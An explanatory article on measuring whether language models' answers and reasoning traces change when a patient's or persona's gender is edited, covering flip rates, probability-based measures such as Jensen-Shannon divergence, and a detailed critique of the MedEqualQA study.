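# Do identical answers hide different reasoning? Language models under demographic changes

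## What does it mean for two identical answers to rest on different reasoning?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it. People ask these models about patients, job applicants and themselves, which raises the question of whether a model treats two people alike when they differ only in sex, race or another detail of identity. Researchers usually test this by changing that detail in the question and checking whether the answer changes. Fewer also compare the explanations that come with the answers, because a model can give two people the same answer and justify it differently.

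In an invented case, a 64-year-old retired shipyard worker, a smoker for thirty years, has had a cough for three months and has lost weight, and a chest X-ray shows a new shadow. Someone asks a model to choose the next step from four options, then asks again in the same words, except that the patient is "he" the first time and "she" the second. Both responses pick option C, a CT scan. The "he" response justifies the scan by citing asbestos dust from the shipyard, which can cause cancer decades later. The "she" response cites the patient's smoking and never mentions the shipyard.

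The final answer is the option, diagnosis or decision that the model commits to at the end of its response, such as option C. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that comes before or with the final answer. A demographic edit changes a demographic detail, such as "he" to "she", and leaves every other fact the same.

The pronoun may not have caused the difference between the two responses. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random, favoring the likelier ones. Early draws affect later ones. If "asbestos" comes up in the first sentence, the argument will probably focus on the shipyard; if "smoking" comes up, it will probably focus on the cigarettes. Asking the identical question twice can therefore produce two different arguments.

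### Four possible outcomes

A demographic edit can leave the answer alone or change it, and it can leave the reasoning alone or change it. That gives four combinations, here filled in with the shipyard patient:

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | CT scan for both, because of the shipyard both times | CT scan for both, because of the shipyard for "he" and the cigarettes for "she" |
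| **Changed answer** | The shipyard comes up both times, but "he" gets a CT scan and "she" a repeat X-ray in six weeks | "He" gets a CT scan because of the shipyard; "she" gets a repeat X-ray because smokers often cough |

The top right cell is the one at issue: same answer, different reasoning.

All four cases in the table occur with real models. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) puts the same questions to six models in seven languages and gives examples of each case. Changing the language is not a demographic edit, but the method is the same: change something that ought not to matter, then compare the results. In an example of the top right cell, a model was asked in English and in Spanish whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow, and answered no both times. The English trace covered the design of sandals, the temperature of snow and whether thick socks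 would help. The Spanish trace didn't mention socks and compared sandals with winter boots instead.

In the bottom left, the same reasoning leads to different answers. Sun and colleagues give the example of an insurance question that asked for the difference in yearly premium between two life policies. In English, Spanish and Chinese, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same procedure of taking a rate per $1,000 from a standard table, multiplying by fifteen and picking the nearest option. The question did not supply the table, so the model assumed different rates each time and chose three different options, all wrong. In the bottom right, both the reasoning and the answers differ. DeepSeek-V3.2 said in English that a lifeboat could rescue people in the "Hooke Sea", treating it as an ordinary sea, and said in Hindi that it could not, because the sea is fictional.

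The top left cell is not always safe, because a model can consistently repeat a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 denied in all seven languages that Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency, arguing each time that the label belongs to EU or pan-European bodies, but the benchmark classifies it as one.

A test that compares only final answers records whether the answer changed between the two prompts in each pair. Researchers then compute answer agreement, the share of pairs on which the answer stays the same, or the flip rate, the share on which it changes. Both cells in the top row count equally toward answer agreement, so a model could base its argument on the shipyard for every man and on the cigarettes for every woman and still score 100%. Multiple-choice questions make this worse because they offer only a few options, and many different arguments can lead to each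 one.

Some of those arguments are bad. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of ways to grade such text, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note that a correct answer does not imply a correct trace. They cite ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning steps, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics. A model can produce such a trace by guessing the answer straight from the question and writing steps that do not support it.

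### Which differences count

Two runs almost never produce identical text, so a difference between their traces is not very informative on its own. Sun and colleagues asked bilingual annotators to label the kind of difference they saw, and those labels, with "emphasis" added, form a usable scale.

Differences in wording are the most superficial. "Worked around asbestos" and "had occupational asbestos exposure" make the same claim, and the annotators were instructed to rate such a pair as the same reasoning. Differences in tone also belong at this level. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a study that edits patients' pronouns, lists shifts in tone among its categories but describes them as stylistic.

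Traces can also differ in level of detail. On a physics problem about a compressed gas, a Hindi trace included the given data in its first calculation, while a Russian trace listed them in a separate step. Both then used Boyle's law, converted units and reached about 3.38 atmospheres. The difference would not matter to a physicist. Sun and colleagues were somewhat stricter, and their guide allowed a "partially different" rating when one trace merged steps that the other kept separate.

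Two traces can also contain the same steps in a different order. This is harmless in some arithmetic but less so in a list of possible diagnoses, where a doctor is likely to read the first item as the leading one. A subtler difference is emphasis. Both traces might mention the shipyard and the cigarettes, but one might call the asbestos decisive and the other incidental. Missing content is easier to spot, as in the invented case, where the "she" trace leaves out the shipyard. The highest-level difference is strategy. Sun and colleagues describe a multiple-choice item where one trace eliminates every wrong option and the other goes directly to the right one, and the annotators unanimously judged the two substantially different.

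Two reasoning traces diverge when they differ in order, emphasis, content or strategy. Differences in wording do not count, and differences in level of detail count only when the shorter trace leaves out a claim that the longer one makes. The boundary is sometimes unclear, because a trace that is compressed enough eventually omits claims.

A difference on a higher rung is also not always more important. A trace that rules out every alternative and one that identifies the answer directly may inform a reader equally well, while a small omission could hide a fact a doctor needed. So Sun and colleagues separately asked their annotators to judge, yes or no, whether the difference would change what a reviewer concludes when using the trace to check the answer.

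### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose a study includes the shipyard pair and someone writes that the model's reasoning differs by sex. A reader could take that to mean that the two traces differ, that the pronoun caused the difference, or that the model is biased against women. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

The claim that the traces differ is the easy one to establish. A careful reader can do it for a single pair by comparing the two texts. For thousands of pairs, researchers need an automatic score, which they then need to check against the judgments of careful readers.

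Most of the difficulty is in showing that the demographic change caused the difference in reasoning. If the model argues from the shipyard in 60% of runs and from the cigarettes in 40%, whatever the pronoun, then a randomly drawn "he" response and "she" response have a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of using different arguments, even though the pronoun has no effect.

A second model might be strongly affected by the pronoun, arguing from the shipyard in 90% of "he" runs and only 30% of "she" runs. The share of "he"–"she" pairs that diverge would then be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. A study that collected one response per prompt would report 48% for the first model and 66% for the second, and either figure alone would look alarming. Comparing runs that share a pronoun distinguishes the two models. In the second model, pairs of "he" runs diverge only 18% of the time and pairs of "she" runs 42%,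 both well below 66%. In the first, the rate is 48% whether the pronouns in a pair match or differ.

A baseline comparison measures how much the traces change when the prompt is only rerun or reworded, then checks whether the demographic edit changes them more.

Turning off the randomness does not remove the need for a baseline. Many systems have a setting called temperature, and at zero the software always picks the likeliest next piece of text. A rerun then gives much the same response, so any difference between "he" and "she" comes from the edit. But changing "cough" to "persistent cough" might have altered the trace just as much, in which case the model is sensitive to small changes in a prompt, not to the patient's sex in particular. Sun and colleagues faced the same problem when comparing languages. They worked at temperature zero and added a control in which the second prompt was an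 English paraphrase of the first, to separate the effect of a new language from the effect of new words. They list as a limitation that they did not rerun an identical prompt with the randomness switched on. Some current models cannot be set to temperature zero. Moonshot AI's *use thinking models*, a guide for developers, gives the temperature of Kimi K3.1 Pro as fixed at 1.0.

Showing bias also requires a standard for how the two patients ought to be treated. Sex and ancestry are sometimes medically relevant, and a trace that raises pregnancy for only one patient may be good medicine. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which added demographic descriptions to otherwise unchanged clinical cases, measures the drift between explanations separately from stereotyped reasoning. According to the paper, a large drift does not prove bias, because some of the changes may be clinically sensible. A stable explanation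 can still contain a stereotype, so a small drift does not rule out bias either.

One pair of responses about the shipyard patient is not enough to show bias. That would require evidence that responses omit women's occupational exposures more often than men's across many vignettes, and a medical reason to think the exposure matters equally for both.

### What a user gets to read

All of this assumes that the reasoning is available to read. The text a user sees might be the full trace, a summary of it, or an explanation the model wrote after working out the answer. The leading products of late 2026 mostly do not offer the full trace.

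Anthropic's current Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reason in a separate block before they respond. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The block is empty by default, and developers who request its contents receive a summary written by a different model. Claude may refuse if asked to put its internal reasoning in the ordinary response instead.

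OpenAI similarly does not expose the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra through its developer interface and includes a summary only on request. Google's interface outputs only a summary of the model's "raw thoughts", according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, and returns just the final output unless the developer switches summaries on. This documentation covers earlier Gemini versions, but Google Cloud's *Thinking* extends the summaries to Gemini 2.5 "and newer models", and Google Cloud's table of thinking settings includes the Gemini 4 family.

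Some other models still make their full reasoning available. Moonshot AI returns the reasoning of Kimi K3.1 Pro in a separate field of the response. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, can also output its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's hosted models will not do so for now.

This matters for anyone who wants to repeat the research on a current flagship model. Sun and colleagues turned off their models' separate reasoning mode and had them write numbered steps in the response, so the text they compared was all the step-by-step text the models produced. Anthropic does not allow developers to turn thinking off on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to reason at zero effort. These models can still write numbered steps when asked to explain an answer, but they do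 so after reasoning that the user cannot see. Whether those steps match what produced the answer is the question of faithfulness, a large subject of its own.

Summaries can also create or hide differences in reasoning. Suppose the model under test weighs both the shipyard and the cigarettes in its hidden traces for "he" and "she", but the summarizing model keeps only the shipyard for him and only the cigarettes for her. Anyone comparing the summaries would report a difference that isn't in the traces. Conversely, two hidden traces that rest on different facts may both be summarized as "the patient has risk factors for lung cancer".

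## What can a count of matching answers miss?

Answer agreement is the share of prompt pairs that get the same answer before and after an edit, and the flip rate is one minus that share. Suppose a researcher asks about ten patients, first as "he" and then as "she", with five options each time:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" | C | A | E | B | D | C | A | C | B | E |
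| "She" | C | A | E | D | D | C | A | C | B | A |
| Correct | C | A | E | B | D | C | A | C | B | A |

The answers differ for patients 4 and 10, so agreement is 80% and the flip rate is 20%.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. A model that picked at random among five options would match itself one time in five on average, or on two of the ten patients. If it picked C 60% of the time and each other option 10% of the time, the chance of a match would be 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 40%. To put tests with different chance levels on one scale, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales agreement as (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), so that chance-level agreement becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1. An agreement of 80% becomes 0.75 if chance is 20%, and 0.67 if chance is 40%.

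Random guessing is a low baseline for a model that knows the subject. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), the chance level should also take accuracy into account. In the table, the model answers 90% of the prompts in each version correctly. If its mistakes on the "he" prompts were unrelated to its mistakes on the "she" prompts, both answers would still be right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Agreement of 80% is therefore about what a model this accurate would produce even if the edit completely changed which questions it got wrong.

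### Equal averages over different questions

A researcher who compared only the accuracy of the two versions would find no difference, because both score 90%. But the "he" version gets patient 4 right and patient 10 wrong, and the "she" version does the reverse.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CHOIR*, found this pattern with gendered personas. They told Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, to play a character while solving the 1,319 math word problems of a benchmark called GSM8K. The pronoun belonged to the character, not to anyone in the problem. One character was a construction worker petitioning for a sibling's immigration case, and the prompts differed only in "his", "her" or "their". The model solved 29.41% of the problems as the "his" character and 29.49% as the "her" character, a gap of one problem. The problems it solved were not the same ones:

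| | "Her" right | "Her" wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **"His" right** | 315 | 73 |
| **"His" wrong** | 74 | 857 |

On 147 problems, or 11%, one version was right and the other wrong. The flip rate is at least that high, and probably higher, because the two versions can also give different wrong answers.

The paper describes this as pronouns leading to distinct reasoning paths, but the table reports only the number of correct answers. The paper does include one set of traces, for a problem about a $400 wallpaper that costs 20% less to make at home. Under three personas, the model subtracted the $80 saving and reached the correct answer, $320. It stopped there in one trace, added the saving back to get $400 in another, and doubled $320 to get $640 in the third.

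The comparison also does not show that gender was responsible. Dong and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely next piece of text, so random sampling does not explain the 147 problems, but they did not test whether a neutral rewording of the character would have affected as many. Another experiment in the paper suggests that it might have. Their method for improving accuracy merges the model's predictions under several personas. With a larger Llama model, it reached 82.1% accuracy when the personas differed only in gender and 80.3% when they were picked at random. Most of the useful variety seems to come from changing the persona, whether or not the change concerns gender.

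Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, kept each persona fixed and varied the prompt format and temperature. They divided the number of questions a model got right in every setting by the number it got right in at least one. For the construction worker pair, this ratio would be 315/462, or 68%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, barely changed across 48 settings, with a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. The set of questions it got right changed a great deal, and its ratio was only about 42%. That figure is not comparable with the 68%, because 48 settings give a model far more chances to miss a question than two do.

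Larger and newer models are steadier, but the effect does not vanish. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, asked each exam question 20 times with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front and 20 times without them. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose by 0.3 points with the added words. Accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 10 points, after a correction for sampling noise, but gains on other questions offset these losses in the average. The flip rate compares answers pair by pair, so flips in opposite directions do not cancel out. But because it does not record the direction of flips, it cannot show whether they favored one group.

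### Shifts that do not cross the threshold

The flip rate also doesn't measure how close an answer came to changing. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after an edit. The most likely answer is "yes" both times, so a test that records only that answer counts no flip, although the probability of "no" has tripled.

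*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examined what happens when the options of a multiple-choice question are reordered. The questions whose answers flipped tended to be those where the model had given its two leading options similar probabilities. A randomly chosen question that flipped had a narrower gap between those options than a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many questions were close calls for the model. An edit can shift two models' probabilities by the same amount, yet flip many answers in one and hardly any in the other.

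Yang and colleagues show how much the two kinds of measurement can differ. They gave Qwen3-32B, another open model from Alibaba, 4,472 real professional biographies and asked it to choose whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Half the biographies were of professors and half of nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They then swapped the gender of every gendered term and compared the effect with that of paraphrasing about as much of the text.

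The researchers measured the model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". Zero means the two are equally likely, and positive numbers favor "professor". Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5. If the model was evenly split, this would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Yet the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the gender swap than with the paraphrase.

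The two results are compatible because the model was rarely close to undecided. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, and at log-odds of 15 the model gives "nurse" a probability of about one in three million. Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 raises that probability to one in two million, and the answer is still "professor". If the log-odds followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 17, such a shift would change the answer for only about 1% of biographies.

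The log-odds are better evidence of a gender effect than the flips are. Swapping the gender moved the scores in a consistent direction, toward "nurse" for women and "professor" for men, whereas there is no obvious reason for rewording a text to favor one profession. The shift would matter little in software that sorts biographies into two groups, because nearly everyone would end up in the same group either way. It would matter more in software that ranks people by score, where a man could rank above an otherwise identical woman, although half a unit is small compared with the differences between biographies.

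Edits that don't involve gender can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) covers decision models, which return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. Edits such as inserting an incorrect judgment moved these probabilities by about 3 to 9 percentage points on average, even where the decision stayed the same. Sometimes, though, the probabilities barely change either. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) had Mistral-7B predict how different groups of Americans answer survey questions. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted probabilities by less than 2% of their error, measured against real survey data.

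### A measure that uses the probabilities

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, whether or not the top answer changes. It starts by averaging the two sets to get a midpoint, then measures how far each one is from that midpoint and averages the two distances. If P holds the probabilities of the options before the edit and Q those after it:

M = ½ (P + Q)

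JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which appears in each half of the formula. It is the sum, over all options k, of the probability P(k) times the logarithm of P(k)/M(k). With base-2 logarithms, JSD ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to 1, when no option has a nonzero probability in both.

When the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the midpoint is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", and the JSD is about 0.021. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 gives only 0.007, because a ten-point change is proportionally smaller in the middle of the scale than near the end. Only the second fall changes the answer, so the JSD and the count of matching answers rank the two changes in opposite order.

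JSD has no sign, so a shift toward "nurse" and an equal shift toward "professor" can score the same. Its values are also hard to interpret. In the biography experiment, the gender swap's average JSD exceeded the paraphrase's by 0.005, a difference that means little to most readers. Yang and colleagues recommend JSD for detecting an effect and the change in log-odds for describing the effect's size and direction.

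### When almost every answer is the same

A model that answers "yes" to everything has 100% agreement under any edit. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found nearly this behavior in Qwen3.5-9B. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, they asked the model whether the first sentence in a pair was more stereotypical than the second. It said yes to essentially every pair, and still said yes when the two sentences were swapped.

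A model can also choose the correct answer consistently while its probabilities favor one group. The same audit included Jev, a commercial decision model released in September 2026. One of its tests asks questions about two people without giving enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "can't answer". Jev chose it on 99.5% of these questions and so had a bias score near zero. But when asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave a probability of 0.64 to "can't answer", 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the line cook. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues recalculated the bias score from probabilities instead of chosen answers, Jev's score went up in all eleven categories of the test. For five other models the new score was no higher than the old one, so chosen answers do not always conceal bias.

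Answers to medical questions can be just as lopsided. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 100 patients needed resources such as lab tests or a specialist referral, and it answered yes for 99. Suppose the probability of "yes" in such a test is 0.99 for every man and 0.97 for every woman. Women would then get a "no" three times as often as men. If each answer is a random draw, about four of the 100 pairs of answers would differ, against about two if the women's probability were also 0.99. A researcher could not reliably tell those numbers apart, and at temperature zero every answer would be "yes", so no pair would differ.

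Yang and colleagues used simulations to find out which metrics could detect an effect under these conditions. They started with the real log-odds of two Llama models on three yes-or-no questions about the patients. For each patient, they created a baseline version and an edited version by adding random noise to the log-odds, with extra noise in the edited version to represent the effect of the edit. They varied the amount of extra noise and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. In each simulation, they checked whether a statistical test detected that the edited answers had moved more than the baseline answers.

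JSD and KL, which use the probabilities directly, detected moderate effects reliably. The flip rate detected an effect only about 5% of the time, as often as the test would raise a false alarm if the edit did nothing. Two other measures based on the yes-or-no answers did no better: mutual information, which captures how well the answer before the edit predicts the answer after it, and the phi coefficient, the correlation between the two sets of answers. On the question with 99 "yes" answers, mutual information and phi detected nothing at any effect size, while JSD and KL worked as well as before.

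The simulation somewhat favors the probability-based metrics, because they use the exact probabilities while the others use one random yes or no drawn from them. Many real studies ask each question several times instead. But the biographies, which are real data, show the same ordering. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller Qwen3-8B showed a clear gender effect in JSD (p ≈ 0.00002), but its extra flips were not statistically significant (p = 0.093). A more sensitive metric also does not create spurious effects. On the actual patient questions, neither JSD nor KL showed an effect of gender beyond the paraphrase baseline.

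Another remedy is to set aside questions that a model nearly always answers the same way. The decision test in *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) contained many requests that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always granted or nearly always refused. The paper therefore reports the influence of age, gender and ethnic background twice, once for all requests and once for only those with an average "yes" probability between 5% and 95%.

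### Models that do not reveal their probabilities

JSD requires the probability of each option. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open-weight model but often not from a commercial one; Yang and colleagues give Claude as an example. Dong and colleagues used only open models because their method needed the full list of token probabilities, and OpenAI's interface returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

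A researcher can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but detecting a small shift takes many answers. Ten answers would usually include nine or ten "yes" responses if the probability of "yes" is 0.95, and eight or nine if it is 0.85. Yang and colleagues collected ten answers to each version of a prompt. In some conditions, all twenty answers across the two versions matched for 93 of the 100 patients, so those patients contributed nothing to the test.

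All of these losses concern the answer alone. Yang and colleagues ran the biography experiment with Qwen3's thinking mode turned off, so they found the gender effect in the choice between "professor" and "nurse" and had no reasoning traces to compare.

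## What did the MedEqualQA study find when it changed patients' pronouns?

MedEqualQA comes closer than any other study so far to the invented case of the shipyard worker. Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, medical exam questions in three versions with different patient pronouns and compared the reasoning traces. They found the traces very similar overall, with differences in some places "even when final diagnoses remain unchanged". Their figures support the overall similarity, but give much less support to the claim that the diagnoses stayed the same.

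### From 2,000 questions to 69,000 prompts

Ghosh and colleagues took their 2,000 US-style questions from the project behind *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (2024). That paper introduced EquityGuard, a training method meant to keep a patient's social circumstances from influencing models that answer medical questions or match patients with clinical trials.

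Board-certified physicians then marked the clinically decisive phrases in each question. In one question, a large newborn boy has swelling, tenderness and crepitus (a crackling feel) over his left collarbone after a long labor, and the model has to choose the next step in management. The physicians marked seven phrases in this question, including "prolonged labor", "crepitus" and "asymmetric Moro reflex" (a lopsided startle response).

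The researchers used three versions of every question: the original, a gender-swapped version and a non-binary version. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, made the gender-swapped version by changing "he" to "she" and "she" to "he". NeuTral Rewriter, a program that rewrites English in gender-neutral terms, made the non-binary version.

The instructions to Llama covered titles and nouns as well as pronouns, with "man" becoming "woman" and "boy" becoming "girl". Followed literally, they would have the newborn "delivered at term to a 26-year-old man", although Llama may have left the mother unchanged. The average prompt also grew from 140 tokens (the small pieces in which models read text) to 143 in the gender-swapped version and 148 in the non-binary one. Replacing "he" with "they" should barely change the length, so Llama may have altered other wording too.

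Finally, the researchers made copies of each question, each with one marked phrase deleted, and corrected the grammar with a program. The newborn question would have eight forms, the complete one and seven with a phrase missing. According to the paper, the average question had about 12 marked phrases and so about 13 forms, which would give 26,000 prompts for each pronoun version. The stated total is 23,000 for each version, or 69,000 altogether, and nothing in the paper explains the difference.

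If 2,000 of each 23,000 prompts are the complete questions, the other 91% lack a phrase that a physician considered decisive. Often this will not matter. The newborn's fracture, for example, is still obvious without the word "tenderness". But some deletions will leave two options about equally plausible, and a model's answer changes most easily in those cases. The study's averages therefore mostly describe incomplete questions and might be different for the complete ones alone, which Ghosh and colleagues do not report separately.

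The MedEqualQA paper also doesn't describe removing questions where the patient's sex is medically relevant. Two of its authors had worked on an earlier benchmark that took this precaution. Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *DiversityMedQA*, changed the gender and ethnicity of patients in medical board exam questions and filtered the edits to make sure they did not change the clinical outcome, so that any remaining gap in performance would point to bias. The marked phrases in MedEqualQA include "gestational age" and "hirsutism", which means male-pattern hair growth in a woman. If a hirsute patient becomes "he", the model should reason differently.

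The researchers compared GPT-4.1's responses to the three versions of each question. They used whole-text similarity, which gives each pair of complete traces a single score, where 1 means the scoring software rated the two texts identical in meaning. They did not name the model that produced the scores, give GPT-4.1's temperature, or report a comparison between repeated runs of one prompt.

### How similar the traces were

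Each row of this table summarizes about 23,000 pairs of traces:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and gender-swapped | 0.844 | 0.729 | 0.929 |
| Gender-swapped and non-binary | 0.847 | 0.730 | 0.931 |
| Non-binary and original | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.938 |

Nine out of ten pairs of original and gender-swapped traces have similarity scores between 0.729 (the 5th percentile) and 0.929 (the 95th). It is hard to say whether these scores are high. Two traces about the same newborn and the same answer options will share much of their vocabulary whatever they conclude, which raises their similarity, but changing "the boy" to "the girl" may lower it a little.

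The averages also cannot show how the model treats women compared with men. The original questions include patients of both sexes, so the gender-swapped set does too, although Ghosh and colleagues' methods section describes the comparisons as male with female, female with non-binary and non-binary with male. The same average therefore includes pairs in which a woman was changed to a man and pairs in which a man was changed to a woman. Even if the pairs were sorted by sex, a similarity score would measure only how similar the two traces are, not which patient got the better reasoning.

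The three averages differ by at most 0.012. With 2,000 questions, this gap is probably not due to chance, but it is small compared with the spread within each row. It could also come from the editing tools, since Llama produced one set of edits and NeuTral Rewriter the other.

The numbers in the paper's text don't match its table. The text gives an average of 0.82 ± 0.03, but the three averages in the table come to about 0.85. If the ± 0.03 is a standard deviation, it is also too small. On a bell curve, only about one pair in 700 would then score below 0.73, but the paper puts 5% of pairs there. The percentiles in the table imply a standard deviation of about 0.06. The traces still appear fairly similar overall, but these discrepancies make small differences between the averages harder to trust.

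Ghosh and colleagues define the "reasoning instability region" as the bottom 5% of pairs, those scoring below about 0.73, and treat its existence as a finding. But every set of scores has a bottom 5%, so the region would exist even if the pronouns had no effect. How low the cutoff falls could be informative, but 0.73 means little without the cutoff for pairs that have the same pronouns.

### What the hand-labeled pairs contained

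To see what lay behind the low scores, Ghosh and colleagues took 200 pairs from each comparison, all within 0.01 of the 5th percentile, and labeled the differences by hand:

| Category | What differs between the traces | Original and swapped | Swapped and non-binary | Non-binary and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor shift | Which clinical fact the model treats as most decisive | 167 | 162 | 162 |
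| Differential reordering | The order or priority of the reasoning steps | 166 | 162 | 160 |
| Management rationale | Whether a diagnostic step or pathway is included | 38 | 48 | 46 |
| Tonal shift | How assertive or formal the wording is | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | | 376 | 384 | 373 |

The totals are nearly twice the number of pairs. According to the method description, each pair received "a category label", but the labelers must have given many pairs more than one, unless the sample was larger than stated. The comparison of original and gender-swapped traces found 167 factor shifts and 166 reorderings, so if there were only 200 pairs, at least 133 had both.

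The overlap was probably even larger. The paper reports that about 80% of pairs had a factor shift or a reordering, and roughly the same share had a factor shift, so nearly every pair with one label must also have had the other. The two categories would then be close to a single finding, which makes some sense because a model that treats a different fact as decisive will often mention it earlier.

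Very few of the labels are for tone. This is the study's best evidence that the low scores reflect more than style, and it suggests that pairs in this band usually differ in emphasis or order.

The researchers labeled no pairs with average or high similarity scores, so it is unknown whether a reader would find the same differences in them. If 80% of pairs scoring 0.85 also contained a factor shift, a low score would not indicate anything unusual. The labeled pairs come from a narrow band around the cutoff for the "instability region", so some lie just outside that region and the least similar pairs are left out. It is also unclear who labeled the pairs, whether more than one person judged each one, or whether there was a label for pairs with no meaningful difference.

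Ghosh and colleagues also link each category to particular clinical phrases. They associate factor shifts with pancytopenia (a shortage of all types of blood cell), reordering with blood type and social anxiety disorder, and management rationale with asthma and low blood pressure. They give no counts for these links and do not say whether each phrase remained in the question or had been deleted. Their examples don't follow the pattern, since the one for reordering is a child with asthma and the one for management rationale is a child with pancytopenia. This mismatch is not surprising if most pairs had several labels, but it leaves little reason to think that each kind of difference has its own clinical trigger.

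### Whether the final answers stayed the same

In their introduction, Ghosh and colleagues say they will measure differences in both outcomes and traces, but they report results only for the traces. They don't give answer agreement, flip rate or accuracy for any version, although they could have calculated all three from their data, since GPT-4.1 ended its responses by naming an option.

Without those numbers, nobody can tell how many of the low-scoring pairs have the same answer but different reasoning, and how many have different answers. Changed answers are most likely to be in the low-scoring group, because an argument for option A usually has less in common with an argument for option E than with another argument for A.

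The appendix includes one pair of traces for each category:

| Category | Versions | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factor shift | Original and non-binary | A (occupational exposure) and E (radiation therapy) |
| Differential reordering | Gender-swapped and non-binary | C (albuterol, an asthma drug) and B (bronchoscopy) |
| Management rationale | Gender-swapped and non-binary | E (leukemia) and C (aplastic anemia) |
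| Tonal shift | Original and gender-swapped | D and D (dilated cardiomyopathy) |

The answer changes in three of the four examples. The definition of management rationale includes the words "despite identical outcomes", but its example shows two different diagnoses. According to its caption, the diagnoses would lead to different tests, so the researchers had noticed the change.

The tonal example is the only one in which the model gives the same answer to both versions. The model has to pick the most likely consequence of leaving a patient's strep throat untreated. In both traces, it explains that strep can lead to rheumatic fever and heart damage. In the gender-swapped trace, it also mentions a kidney complication and describes the heart condition as rare. A strict reader could count the kidney complication as a difference in content, but it is irrelevant to the answer.

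Four examples cannot show how often answers changed across the study. Papers tend to print vivid cases, and there may be hundreds of pairs in which GPT-4.1 gave the same diagnosis for different reasons, but the paper does not include one. Its abstract also mentions divergence in "guideline anchors", meaning the clinical guidelines that a trace relies on. However, guidelines are not among the four categories, and none of the eight printed traces cites one.

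### Findings that appear in only one trace

In each of the three pairs with different answers, one trace includes a clinical finding that is important to the answer and absent from the other trace.

In the example of a factor shift, a 70-year-old retired shipbuilder who smoked and had chest radiation for a lymphoma is now short of breath. The task is to pick the greatest risk factor. In the original version, GPT-4.1 noted that the X-ray showed hazy patches at the base of the lungs and calcified pleural plaques, which are hardened areas on the lung lining and a classic sign of asbestos exposure. It picked occupational exposure because of the plaques. In the non-binary version, it listed only the hazy patches and picked radiation. It even argued against asbestos on the grounds that such cases often show pleural plaques, although this patient has them.

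In the reordering example, a three-year-old has a cough, with wheezing and weak breath sounds on the right side. In the non-binary version, GPT-4.1 reported that the X-ray showed an unusually clear right lung with faint markings. It concluded that the child had inhaled an object and chose bronchoscopy, which uses a camera to look inside the airways. In the gender-swapped version, GPT-4.1 wrote that the X-ray was "not shown, but presumably relevant", and chose to treat the child for asthma.

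The non-binary question may also have been missing information. In the gender-swapped trace, the model refers several times to the child's known history of asthma. In the non-binary trace, it does not state that the child has asthma, and it treats the family's allergies as a hint of "possible atopy/asthma". The differences between the traces would be natural if the gender-swapped question lacked the X-ray result and the non-binary question lacked the word "asthma", one of the phrases the physicians marked.

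The last example is a nine-year-old with fever, bleeding and low counts of every type of blood cell. In the non-binary version, GPT-4.1 cited a very low count of reticulocytes, or young red blood cells, as a sign that the bone marrow had stopped producing them. It chose aplastic anemia, a failure of the marrow. In the gender-swapped version, it listed other laboratory values but not the reticulocyte count, and chose leukemia.

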